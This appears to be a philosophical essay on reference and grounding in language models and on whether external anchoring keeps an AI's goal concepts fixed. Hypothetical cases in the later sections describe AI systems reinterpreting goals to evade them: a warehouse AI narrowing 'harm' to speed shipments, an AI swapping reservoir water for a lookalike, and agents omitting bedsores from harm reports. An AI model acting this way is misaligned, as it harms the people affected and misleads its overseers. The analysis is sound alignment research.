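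Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored picture of a dog or a database entry is itself a representation, so something must still explain what makes it about dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, and he could reply that a picture from a camera is causally connected to the dog in front of it. But then the causal connection is what makes the picture about the dog, and linking a word to the picture only extends that reference to the word. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

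On the historical account, a model's states are connected to the world through its training texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the chain through which people learn about things they have never encountered, such as enriched uranium. Uranium affected physicists, who wrote about it, and their writing shaped the state that leads the model to produce the word "uranium". If the word can inherit its reference, as Koch argues, it seems arbitrary to deny that the state producing it can too. On this account, the state also need not resemble uranium or anything in a physicist's head.

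However, every effect carries some information about its causes, as smoke does about fire, so a history of this kind is not enough to settle what a state is about. A state in the network that carries information about uranium also carries information about physicists, publishers and the English language. A word's established use selects one of these, but a state in the middle of a network has no established use and may respond to "cancer", "tumor" and the sign of the zodiac. History also doesn't distinguish a state that the network relies on from one that training left there by accident. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add a second requirement.

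### What training selected a state to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Teleosemantic theories explain content in a similar way. Cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did, so their function is to carry information about edges. In some optical illusions, they respond where there is no edge. In these theories, misrepresentation is this failure to perform their function.

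*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the paper, therefore sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps indirectly, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Learning counts as selection, as evolution does, because it can also preserve some states and remove others.

A language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback gives the clearest reason to doubt that its states have functions that concern only text. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Direct preference optimization, a common method, then adjusts the network to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. A state that helps the model say correctly that aspirin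 doesn't cure melanoma survives this process because it carries information about what aspirin does. The standard it has to meet depends on the drug, and not only on which words usually follow "aspirin". They add that helpfulness and harmlessness are also standards about the world, because whether an answer harms someone depends on what happens when people act on it.

A weakness of the function account is that judges reward the answers they believe are true. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one in 950. A state that tracks the truth leads to a reward 950 times, while a state that tracks the judges' opinions leads to one every time. Tracking opinions seems to explain the selection better, so the function account may imply that the model's states are about what judges think of aspirin rather than about aspirin itself. Harm is an even harder case, because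 judges usually read an answer without seeing what anyone does with it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about the determinacy of content misguided if one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. One can then assign the content that best explains the system's success. But which content that is depends on what counts as success. The judges' opinions best explain a high score in training, while the facts about aspirin best explain success at giving users true answers. The problem is smaller when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for instance when training software runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

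The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if feedback training made the difference between having content and having none, because it is a fairly small addition to pretraining and isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content and an impressive system might have none. Their view also doesn't require feedback training to create the states. According to their later Brains Blog post about the paper, states persist through this training because of the information they carry. So a state that pretraining produced could acquire a new function by surviving feedback training, much as a feather that first kept an animal warm could later acquire the function of helping it fly.

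They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough. Texts can state the same fact in many ways. A set of texts might state the capitals of 200 countries in 500 ways each, which makes 100,000 sentences. A network could store all of those sentences, or it could store 200 facts and 500 sentence patterns, which is only 700 items. Since a network can't memorize most of its training texts, training pushes it to develop states that track whatever the texts describe.

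Othello fits this argument well. A state that tracked the board would have helped the network predict moves in many games, so training would have tended to preserve it, and the interventions show that the network relied on it. This is evidence that the state has a function as well as a history. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, and most writing is less orderly. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce such functions only in limited domains. The interventions would also have given the same results whether the transcripts came from tournaments on physical boards or from a program that generated legal moves. They show that the state tracks a position, but not whether any physical board was ever in that position.

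On this view, training a model on images does not necessarily make its internal states about the things pictured. CLIP, a 2021 system, was trained only to match pictures with their captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking dogs rather than patterns in pictures of dogs. They think the case is stronger for some newer robots, because training connects what the robot sees and does to whether it succeeds.

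Wojciech Kryszak, who commented on the blog post, worries that the account includes too much, because engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide them successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that one of these states represents the oven's temperature, since they don't claim that content requires a mind or any understanding. This makes their conclusion easier to believe but less exciting, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it lets us distinguish a state that is wrong about aspirin from one that has nothing to do with aspirin, which matters to someone who wants to correct the model's answers.

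### Meaning from the relations between states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that an expression can have meaning without referring to anything. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, and they can work out that a king of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio although there is no such king. These examples count against Bender and Koller's assumption that a system without reference has no meaning.

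Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp". Someone who knows the term can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. She couldn't learn that these would count as stamps from a list of the stamps she has seen. They would count because people would pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. When credit cards came along, people saw at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp was already connected to that of payment. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, and that researchers should look for meaning in how a system's internal states relate to one another. In their view, one can't determine what a system means from its training data, its design or the task it was trained on, which is almost the opposite of the historical and functional accounts.

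Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They think that "water" meant something before anyone knew water's chemistry, and that the discovery that water is H2O enriched the concept and even revised its reference. Putnam would deny that the reference changed. This disagreement matters for AI systems that revise their own concepts. If conceptual role fixes reference, a system that learns a better theory of harm may thereby change what its concept of harm refers to.

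Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to dynamical systems, where one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. They also cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that a model trained only on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of color, such as which colors are similar. Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired color words with points in a numerical color space, and the models could then place other colors. Piantadosi and Hill take this to suggest that the models already had the right relations between colors and only needed to learn how to line them up with the real ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the same experiment as an example of a task that concerns the world, since a correct answer depends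 on what the color is like. The result doesn't favor structure over function, because a model could have the right relations and also use them for such a task.

An old objection to structural accounts is that structure is too easy to match. Four states arranged in a square could stand for the four seasons, or equally well for four people around a card table. Søgaard, who defends a mixture of internal and external sources of reference, replies that a language model's structure is harder to match. The model's vectors have fixed distances between them, and people can recognize many of the relations, such as one thing being a kind of another. With thousands of concepts, a good match would be unlikely to happen by accident.

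He supports this with research on translation. One system can learn word vectors from English and another from German, without any data showing that "Hund" means "dog". When researchers rotate one set of vectors to line up with the other, "Hund" often lands near "dog", because the two words have similar relations to other words in their languages. Other researchers have aligned language models with image systems and with recordings of brain activity, and work from 2025 reports similar geometry in models with different designs.

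These results are good evidence that models have learned more than the order of words. But they match one representation to another, and so far nothing in the match connects either of them to dogs. Søgaard acknowledges this limitation and calls such a match weak referential semantics, as opposed to strong referential semantics, which would connect words to the world itself. A latitude probe is also evidence of structure, since it shows that a model's activations for cities are laid out partly like a map. But we can't infer that the map is about Italy without asking where it came from.

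In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's stricter version of the structural account, a match gives a state content only if the system uses the match and the match helps to explain the system's success. Søgaard argues that language models satisfy this, because studies have found that models whose structure better matches other languages or databases of facts also do better at various tasks. But longer training could improve both the match and the performance, so a stronger test would be to damage the match and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that should depend on it. Shea's requirement brings the structural account close to the functional one, since what a state does for the system then matters to its content on both accounts.

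### Profiles and degrees of reference

In his recent paper *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee of Sungkyunkwan University tries to combine inherited reference with structure. He accepts that a model can inherit reference from human texts, but thinks this doesn't explain how a model that has read about both Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, writes about the right one. He suggests that reference involves a profile, which is a set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that lets people converge on the same thing. People build their profiles partly from what they have seen and done. A model gets only the traces these profiles leave in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across the network. The surrounding text determines which relations become active.

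Rhee cites research that has found states in models that respond to particular entities, as well as directions related to emotions. He calls this evidence indirect and doesn't claim that models refer as people do. He concludes that they may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human practice. The findings fit his account, but they would also fit Piantadosi and Hill's, because a state could be part of a rich network of associations whether or not it had inherited a referent.

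Rhee's thesis doesn't require reference to come in degrees, even though a profile can be more or less complete. Luke's case suggests that it doesn't, since he has almost no profile for Peano and knows far less about him than a historian does, but refers to him just as fully. Degrees of reference are more plausible when a state has a mixed history, as in a model trained on texts from both of Burge's communities. If nine tenths of the texts used "arthritis" only for joints, one could say that the corresponding state refers mainly to the narrower class of ailments. It would then be hard to say whether the model's claim about a patient's thigh was simply false or false to a degree of nine tenths.

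### The same weights on two planets

The three accounts of internal states also differ on models trained on word-for-word identical texts from Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose that a laboratory on each planet trains one of these models on texts from before 1750, when chemists couldn't yet tell the two liquids apart. Training starts from random weights (the strengths of the network's connections), which a program generates from a number called a seed. Both laboratories use the same seed, software and order of texts, so every step of training is the same calculation and the two networks end up with exactly the same weights. A probe for "water" will find the same direction in both, and any intervention will have the same effects in both.

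On the historical account, the two "water" states refer to different liquids, just as the two models' words do. The functional account agrees if pretraining can give states functions that concern the world. On Earth, the state was useful because it tracked how H2O behaves, and on Twin Earth because it tracked how XYZ behaves. If only feedback training can give states such functions, neither state refers to a liquid until judges start checking answers about the liquid in their own lakes.

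Defenders of conceptual role will say the two states have the same meaning, since they have all the same relations to other states. Piantadosi and Hill, who allow reference to be a further aspect of a concept's role, can add that the states differ in reference. But this aspect isn't a relation between internal states, so nobody will find it by examining those states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two similar cases. In one, an untrained network happens to start with the same weights as a trained model. They hold that its states refer to nothing because it has no history, although even brief training would begin to change this. In the other, a network happens to get from pretraining alone the same weights that another model got from pretraining and feedback together. Its states have whatever content pretraining can provide, but they lack the content that the other model's states acquired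 from feedback.

Søgaard finds consequences like these hard to accept. He imagines two companies that each further train a copy of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and end up with identical models. He doubts that the same output from both could mean different things. Externalists can agree with him about most of the output, because both models' words come from the same English texts. They need to claim a difference in meaning only where the further training gave an internal state a new function.

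Another of Søgaard's examples is the reverse case, and it is a bigger problem for a purely historical account. Two models learn from the same texts but start from different random values. Both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door". Because the texts contained only one such sentence, one model has learned to associate slamming with doors, while the other has learned to associate Benny with doors. The shared texts can't explain why only one model has a state connected with slamming, so one has to look inside the models to find out.

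Looking inside a network can show which distinctions it makes and which of its states affect the output. It might reveal, for instance, that a state labeled "harm" responds only to rude words, which would make it a poor candidate for a concept of harm whatever the training texts were about. But the weights alone can't show whether a state refers to H2O or XYZ, or whether it refers to anything at all, because the network that got its weights by chance would pass every test that the trained one passes. To settle those questions, one also needs to know whose texts the developers used and what the judges were checking.

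Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) make a similar separation in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*. Their mathematical framework assigns properties to the positions in a vector and follows what happens to these properties as the network transforms it. They treat this as separate from the questions of when a state really represents something and what gives it that content, and they leave both questions open. They mention Freiesleben, Klein, and Poth and Schuster (all 2026) among the philosophers who disagree about what makes a state represent. In this framework, one could give the two "water" states the same formal description and still disagree about which liquid either of them refers to.

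Even the part that inspection can settle requires care, because researchers usually bring their own categories to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" content, which doesn't match any human concept. A probe fitted to examples that people have labeled "harmful" and "harmless" will return the direction that best matches those labels, even if the network is tracking something else, such as what people tend to complain about. Researchers can test for this with cases where only one of the two is present, such as a harm that nobody notices or a complaint about something harmless. But they can distinguish two candidates only if they can find a case that the network would treat differently depending on which one it tracks, and no text from before 1750 provides such a case for H2O and XYZ.

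## The case that external anchoring would keep an AI's goals fixed

Programmers have to state an AI's goal in terms of some model of the world, and a capable AI will probably improve on that model. If the improved model leaves out the things the goal mentions, the AI can't tell which situations would achieve the goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its new model may contain no atoms, so it has to work out what its goal now requires.

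Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI tries only to maximize the values from its reward channel, and it has that channel whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward only stands in for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward.

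### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. It takes the form of a utility function *U*, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable that state is. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state *s* by finding the old state that it corresponds to and looking up that state's utility:

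*U*new(*s*) = *U*(φ(*s*)).

A new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. In that case φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should pair up the states that play nearly the same role. To find such a map, he also constructs a second one from the old model back to the new, and adjusts both until each model can replace the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, working out the effect there and translating the result back. The two models should also predict the same sensory inputs. De Blanc adds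 up the mismatches using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor really has five places. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found was this:

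| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the new place 5 corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent should keep standing at the right end, as most people would expect.

The result is less reassuring for a different goal. Suppose the builders had told the agent to stand at the third place because it has to cover a drain there that it can't see. With the same map, the five new places get utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent will go to place 4. But the drain might be at place 3. If the builders were pointing at the drain when they introduced the phrase "the third place", an externalist will say that the goal was about that spot all along and that the agent has gone to the wrong place.

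De Blanc's method can't detect this mistake because it compares only the structure and predictions of the two models, not what the old states causally tracked. If the drain had been at place 4, the two models and the map between them would have been unchanged. The same thing would happen to an agent on Earth whose old model has a single state for water, and which later learns that there are two liquids, H2O and XYZ, that behave alike in every way the old model covers. The map would treat both as water. The agent could then fill a reservoir with XYZ and count its goal as achieved, although on Putnam's account the reservoir would contain no water.

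De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Philosophers of science had already spent decades on the related question of whether scientists who replace one theory with another are still talking about the same things.

### The reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend

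In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both argued that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives his example of the word "mass". Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy, so Kuhn concluded that the word doesn't refer to the same thing in both theories. He thought that the meanings of a theory's terms depend on one another, and that the move to Einstein's physics therefore changed the meanings of "space", "time" and "force" along with "mass". If he was right, an AI that made a comparable advance in physics would change the content of any goal it had stated in the old terms.

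According to Floyd (2010), in *Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"*, Putnam developed his causal account of reference partly in response to the idea that meanings change when beliefs do. Putnam separates what scientists associate with a word from what the word refers to. Newton and Einstein associated very different ideas with "mass", but if both referred to the same quantity, we can say that Einstein described it more accurately. As Raatikainen explains, two theories can be compared if their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings of those terms have changed in other ways.

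Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' time could have told apart from gold but that a modern laboratory easily can. Archimedes would have called it gold. Putnam says he would have been wrong, because he would have been claiming that the metal had the same hidden structure as ordinary local pieces of gold. On a rival view, he would have been right, because the Greek word applied to whatever passed the tests of the day. If we could show Archimedes that the metal melted differently or separated into two metals, Putnam thinks he would begin to doubt that it was gold, and would agree that it wasn't once we had explained the difference in structure. Someone who had used the word for whatever passed the tests of the day would have no reason to change his mind.

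Richard Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, writes that scientists accommodate their language to the causal structure of the world, partly through metaphor. On this view, chemists who revise their account of gold are fitting their word more closely to something they were already in contact with.

The reply is weaker than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it shows only that reference can continue through a change of theory, not that it must. Kuhn also knew the causal theory well, and in *Metaphor in science*, his response to Boyd, he says that he would have started from the same papers by Kripke and Putnam. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, discusses how Kuhn could accept parts of that theory and still believe in incommensurability. *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2022) defends Kuhn's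 objection that having the right essential property may be necessary for belonging to a kind but isn't sufficient. For example, ice and steam are also H2O, but it isn't obvious that someone who asks for water has asked for either.

Terms that never referred to anything pose another difficulty. Joseph Priestley thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and he called the gas we know as oxygen "dephlogisticated air". There is no phlogiston, so a causal chain can't lead back to it. Suppose an AI that learned Priestley's chemistry has to keep the air in a mine free of phlogiston. On a simple causal theory, its goal concept refers to nothing, so neither good nor bad air would count as success. De Blanc's method might do better. It would map the goal to the states in modern chemistry that play the most similar part, probably those where the air has plenty of oxygen, which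 is what the miners need.

### The argument applied to goals

For a goal that does refer to something, one can adapt the reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Imagine a city whose AI learned everything it knows from texts written before 1750. The city tells it to protect the water supplies. The AI thinks of water as a clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain, and some time later it reads a modern chemistry textbook. The argument that its goal stays the same has four premises and two conclusions:

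1. When the city gives the instruction, the AI's goal concept "water" refers to H2O because of the liquid that earlier speakers applied the word to, and not because of what the AI believes.
2. By learning chemistry, the AI changes its beliefs about water but doesn't change which liquid those speakers applied the word to.
3. A goal concept keeps its reference as long as the facts that fix its reference stay the same.
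4. So the AI's concept still refers to H2O after it has learned chemistry.
5. Which outcomes achieve a goal depends on what its concepts refer to, and not on what the AI believes about those things.
6. So the same outcomes achieve the AI's goal before and after it has learned chemistry.

The conclusion would rule out some worrying reinterpretations. If "water" applied to whatever fitted the AI's original description, the AI could drain a reservoir, refill it with another clear, tasteless liquid, and be right that it had protected the water supply. Or it might learn that the reservoir contains dissolved calcium, decide that only pure H2O is water, and stop guarding it. On the externalist account, the AI would be mistaken in both cases, just as Archimedes was mistaken about the metal.

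Someone who thinks that reference requires intentions, and that AI systems have none, will reject the first premise. An externalist who accepts it still has to say which likeness to the original samples matters. Ostertag's chemists asked for a glass of water without expecting it to be pure. The city presumably has the same loose standard, and the AI would have to inherit the city's standard too. The second and third premises are also less secure than they look, because later uses of a word become part of its history and have in some real cases changed what it refers to. Finally, the argument covers only which outcomes would achieve the goal, not whether the AI would try to bring them about.

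The argument is also easier to make for "water" than for "harm". Chemists could discover what water is because the samples had a common structure. Boyd (1991) thinks that many other kinds, including social ones, work similarly. He argues that if a kind matters in explanation or prediction, the causal structure of the world determines which properties define it, and people have to discover those properties rather than settle them by convention. Harm may be partly like this. Doctors can discover that some injuries cause others, and an AI told to protect children from harm before anyone knew that lead damages their brains would still have been told to keep lead away from them.

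But the discovery about lead only showed that lead harms people in a way everyone already counted as harm. People also disagree about whether someone is harmed by a lie she never finds out about, or by a painless death, and they may still disagree when they agree on all the causal facts. If nothing in the causal structure of the world or in people's use of the word "harm" settles such a case, external anchoring can't settle it for the AI either.

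### Why a system could not redefine "harm" by deciding to

Conceptual engineers are philosophers who try to improve people's concepts instead of only describing them. Sally Haslanger, for example, has proposed using "woman" roughly for female human beings who are oppressed on the basis of their sex. *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (Koch, 2018) explains why externalism seems to make such changes difficult. Persuading everyone to intend a new meaning would be enough if people's mental states alone fixed what their words mean, but it might not be if meaning also depends on a word's history or on the hidden structure of things. Philosophers call the difficulty of putting such proposals into effect the implementation problem.

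Herman Cappelen, who wrote about AI with Josh Dever, takes an especially strong view of the problem. As Koch reports it, every speaker of a language could believe that a word applies to something, want it to apply and be disposed to apply it, and still be wrong. Cappelen holds that no person or group has much control over how meanings change, and that the processes are usually too messy for anyone to understand. He still thinks philosophers should keep trying to change meanings. Koch replies that it makes little sense to recommend a method with no realistic chance of working.

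Yet people who give goals to AI systems might be glad of this lack of control. For example, an AI that runs a warehouse might be instructed not to harm the staff. It finds that it can ship more parcels by setting a pace that gives people back pain, and it decides that "harm" covers only injuries that need hospital treatment. If the AI's own states fixed what "harm" meant in its goal, this decision might change the meaning, and the AI would then be following its instructions. On Cappelen's view, the decision doesn't change the meaning of "harm", just as a philosopher's article doesn't. The AI is harming people and is wrong to think otherwise, and its owners or the AI itself could discover the mistake.

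External anchoring does help, but mainly by fixing the meaning of the words that people used. The AI could start applying "harm" only to hospital cases in its own working notes, just as the aardvark's owner gave "Napoleon" a new use. That wouldn't change what the company's instructions refer to, since the company wrote them in ordinary English. So people would have a fixed standard for judging the AI, but the AI could still form a different concept and reason with that one.

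*Conceptual engineers shouldn't worry about semantic externalism* (2019) raises a deeper challenge. It argues that if externalism stood in the way of changing what words mean, people could engineer it out of the language. Cappelen and Dever likewise regard externalism as a contingent fact about how people talk. Our words depend on their history because we treat a name's origin as more important than our descriptions of its bearer, and because we accept correction from experts. If we stopped doing both, an internalist theory would fit our language instead. An AI that gave up these habits might therefore come to speak a language in which "harm" meant whatever it decided. A system's own concepts would then stay externally anchored only as long as it remained disposed to defer. The instructions would again be safer, because they belong to a language whose speakers still have those habits.

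Thinkers may also find it hard to stick to a new meaning. Fischer, in *Conceptual control*, draws on psychological experiments to argue that people don't fully control the inferences they make from familiar words. When people read that someone sees a thing, they automatically infer that it is in front of her and that she knows what it is. Philosophers who give a familiar word a new sense can't always suppress inferences that belong only to the old one. A language model that has learned from many ordinary uses of "harm" might have similar trouble reasoning with a narrower sense. That would make its goals somewhat more stable, but it would also hinder developers who had good reason to give the model a technical definition.

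### What many systems could do together

Koch accepts that individuals can't usually change the meaning of a word in their language, but he thinks that groups can. He distinguishes several kinds of control. Someone has immediate control over which letter she types, because a single action is enough, but only long-range control over her weight. No single voter controls the result of an election, although the voters together do. Reaching a climate target takes both many people and a long time, so it is at most under our collective long-range control, and Koch argues that the same is usually true of changing what a word means.

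He illustrates this with a spaceship crew that settles on Twin Earth. The settlers discover that the liquid in the lakes is XYZ and agree that it isn't water, but decide to work toward making "water" refer to it. They can't do this by vote, so parents call the liquid "water" when they warn children about deep lakes, doctors tell patients to drink more "water", and scientists base their articles about "water" on samples of XYZ. Koch applies Evans's theory of dominant sources. As the settlers' memories of Earth fade, XYZ becomes the source of more and more of what they associate with "water", until the word refers to it.

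This is good news for conceptual engineers but not for anyone who relies on external anchoring to keep an AI's goals in place. People change a word's meaning slowly because each of them has to go along with the change. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, all disposed to use a word in the same way, and a single update could change how all of them use it. The copies also write text that people read and that developers may use to train later models. So a change that takes human speakers a long time might be fairly quick for AI systems, which could cause it unintentionally by making the same mistake many times.

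Suppose a hospital's staff have filed 10,000 reports of harm to patients, many of them about bedsores. The hospital then hands the job to AI agents, which file 500 reports a day and always leave out bedsores. After 180 days, the agents have written 90,000 of the 100,000 reports. New nurses who learn what the hospital calls "harm" from the reports will probably not apply the word to bedsores, and they will pass this narrower use of the word on to the next nurses.

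It doesn't follow that the word has changed its reference, because every case the agents report is also a case of harm in the old sense. Contact with those cases can't by itself make the word refer to the narrower class. Koch discusses the same difficulty for Haslanger's proposal, since nearly everyone who is a woman in her sense is also a woman in the traditional sense. He borrows a solution from Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who hold that the descriptions people associate with a word help determine which kind its samples represent. The agents would therefore also have to change what people say harm is, perhaps by rewriting the definition at the top of the report form. Even then, doctors elsewhere would still count bedsores as harm. As long as the nurses defer to them, an outside doctor can correct the hospital's reports, as Burge's doctor corrected his patient.

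This protection depends on who the experts are. *Social externalism and the implementation challenge* (Bartoli 2025) considers the view that experts' usage determines what a word means, which seems to let experts change meanings deliberately. On one version, Power Metasemantics, the outcome depends on how inequality distributes credibility and authority, so it is very difficult, though not impossible, for marginalized groups to change a word's meaning. Bartoli is concerned with human politics, but her point also applies if doctors begin to ask AI systems what counts as harm. The systems would then be among the experts whose usage fixes the word's meaning, and their mistakes could become correct usage. Bartoli thinks problems with the main alternative, Virtue Metasemantics, may support Cappelen's skepticism about our control over meaning. That skepticism would be welcome to people who want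 a word in an AI's goal to keep its meaning.

If the meaning of "harm" did change at the hospital, an earlier instruction might still have its original content, provided that words keep the reference they had when written. But a manager who copied that instruction into a new system after the change would be asking for less than her predecessor did, and this would not show in the wording or in the system's obedience.

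### A system that lacks our concept of harm

External anchoring can only preserve a concept that the system has. Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of the First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov. Their version forbids an AI system to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. They point out that developers can't give a system this law unless it has the concepts of injury and harm. A system that writes fluent English may still lack them, since it could be using our words with meanings of its own.

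To show how different such contents might be, Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that searches huge amounts of data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It reports a single cause and gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as examples. The three may have something important in common, but we have no word for it. Such a system might also sort the ways a life can go badly into categories we wouldn't recognize.

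Cappelen and Dever don't think developers would then have to give up on the First Law, because developers could look for one of the system's own concepts that does a similar job. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. People sometimes do it with each other. If one person uses "ouch" only to express pain and another takes it as a report that the speaker is in pain, they mean different things but understand each other well enough. For harm, Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the system's concept applies to, and considering what role the distinction between flourishing and other lives plays for us.

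A connection with flourishing isn't enough, though. A swindler's concept of an easy victim also depends on how people's lives are going, because it picks out people who are lonely or frightened. An AI that followed a law stated in terms of that concept would protect some people and ignore others for no good reason. Developers would also need to check that the system's concept sorts particular cases much as ours does. If it covered broken bones but not humiliation, external anchoring would make matters worse, because the concept would keep referring only to bodily injury however much the system learned about people. The system would then be right to say that humiliating someone didn't break the law.

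The other option is integration, in which one side acquires the other's concept. Cappelen and Dever mainly consider people learning an AI's concept by deferring to it, and they distinguish two ways to do this. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", that means "has the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Or deference could fix what "gloobish" refers to without being part of its meaning, so that the word stands for the feature itself.

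The distinction matters even more if an AI acquires "harm" by deferring to us. If its word means "whatever people call harm", it can reduce what it calls "harm" by persuading people to apply the word to fewer things. If deference only fixes what the word refers to, the word means harm, just as Putnam's "elm" means elm and not "whatever botanists call an elm", and changing what people call harm doesn't by itself make anyone safer. This second kind of deference is better for a safety instruction, but Cappelen and Dever warn that it is also harder to achieve. Deferring to someone may partly involve thinking that she knows more about the subject, and an AI might copy people's use of "harm" accurately without thinking that they know more.

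## How reference can shift while the word stays the same

Some words have changed their reference while people went on using them, and nobody needs to intend such a change. This is a problem for the argument that external facts would keep an AI's goals fixed, because that argument assumes the facts don't change. Externalists accept that reference can shift in this way but disagree about what causes it, so they would also disagree about when it would happen to an AI system that developers keep retraining.

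### "Madagascar" and "Turnip"

The name "Madagascar" originally belonged to part of the African mainland. As *Proper name change* (1998) explains, Marco Polo applied it to an island off the coast because he wrongly thought he was following native usage. Since he intended to use the name as others did, he met Kripke's condition for receiving it. Kripke's picture therefore seems to imply that Marco Polo was talking about the mainland, that people who got the name through him still are, and that a teacher who tells her class that Madagascar is an island is wrong.

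Gareth Evans used this example against Kripke in 1973. According to the University of Washington course notes *Evans*, he thought the causal connection belonged between the thing itself and the information that speakers associate with its name, rather than between the first naming and later uses of the name, where Kripke had put it. The dominant source of the information that speakers associate with "Madagascar" is now the island, so the name refers to the island. The information has to come from the island, but it doesn't have to be true of it. Evans can therefore agree with Kripke that "Gödel" doesn't refer to Schmidt, who fits what most people believe about "Gödel" but isn't the main source of their information.

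In another of Evans's invented cases, what a name refers to depends on how much older speakers pass on about its original bearer. A boy nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and fifty years later a stranger comes to live nearby as a hermit. The old villagers think the boy has returned and call the hermit "Turnip", which Evans considers a mistake. Younger villagers pick up the name from them, and eventually the old villagers die. If they passed on little about the boy, the hermit becomes the dominant source of what people associate with "Turnip", and it becomes his name. If they passed on a lot, the name may still refer to the boy, in which case the younger villagers would admit, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

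Kripke's answer to the Madagascar case, as López García (2025) notes in *A step toward dynamic externalism*, was that an intention to refer to a particular object can override the intention to preserve a name's reference. People who saw the island and called it "Madagascar" meant that island, whatever they believed about local usage. *Madagascar revisited* (2014), which dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, similarly distinguishes beliefs about a particular object from beliefs about whatever fits a description. A sailor off the coast can have the first kind of belief about the island, but someone who has only heard of Gödel's theorem has no such belief about Schmidt. Michaelson (2022) also defends a version of the causal theory meant to allow for Evans's example.

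If only a new intention can make a name refer to a new object, and language models have no intentions, then a model's words should keep their reference unless people change it. On Evans's account, however, a gradual change in where the model's information comes from could be enough to change what its words refer to, provided that statistical information can take the place of beliefs, as Koch suggests.

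Neither account gives a rule for telling when reference has shifted. Evans doesn't specify what makes a source dominant, and Kripke doesn't specify when one intention overrides another. López García reports Cappelen's view that externalism has always allowed reference to change but gives no method for changing it. López García adds that Cappelen conflates explaining how reference changes with finding a way to change it on purpose. People who want to keep an AI's goal concept fixed need at least the explanation, since they can't guard against a change they can't recognize.

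### Moved to Twin Earth without knowing it

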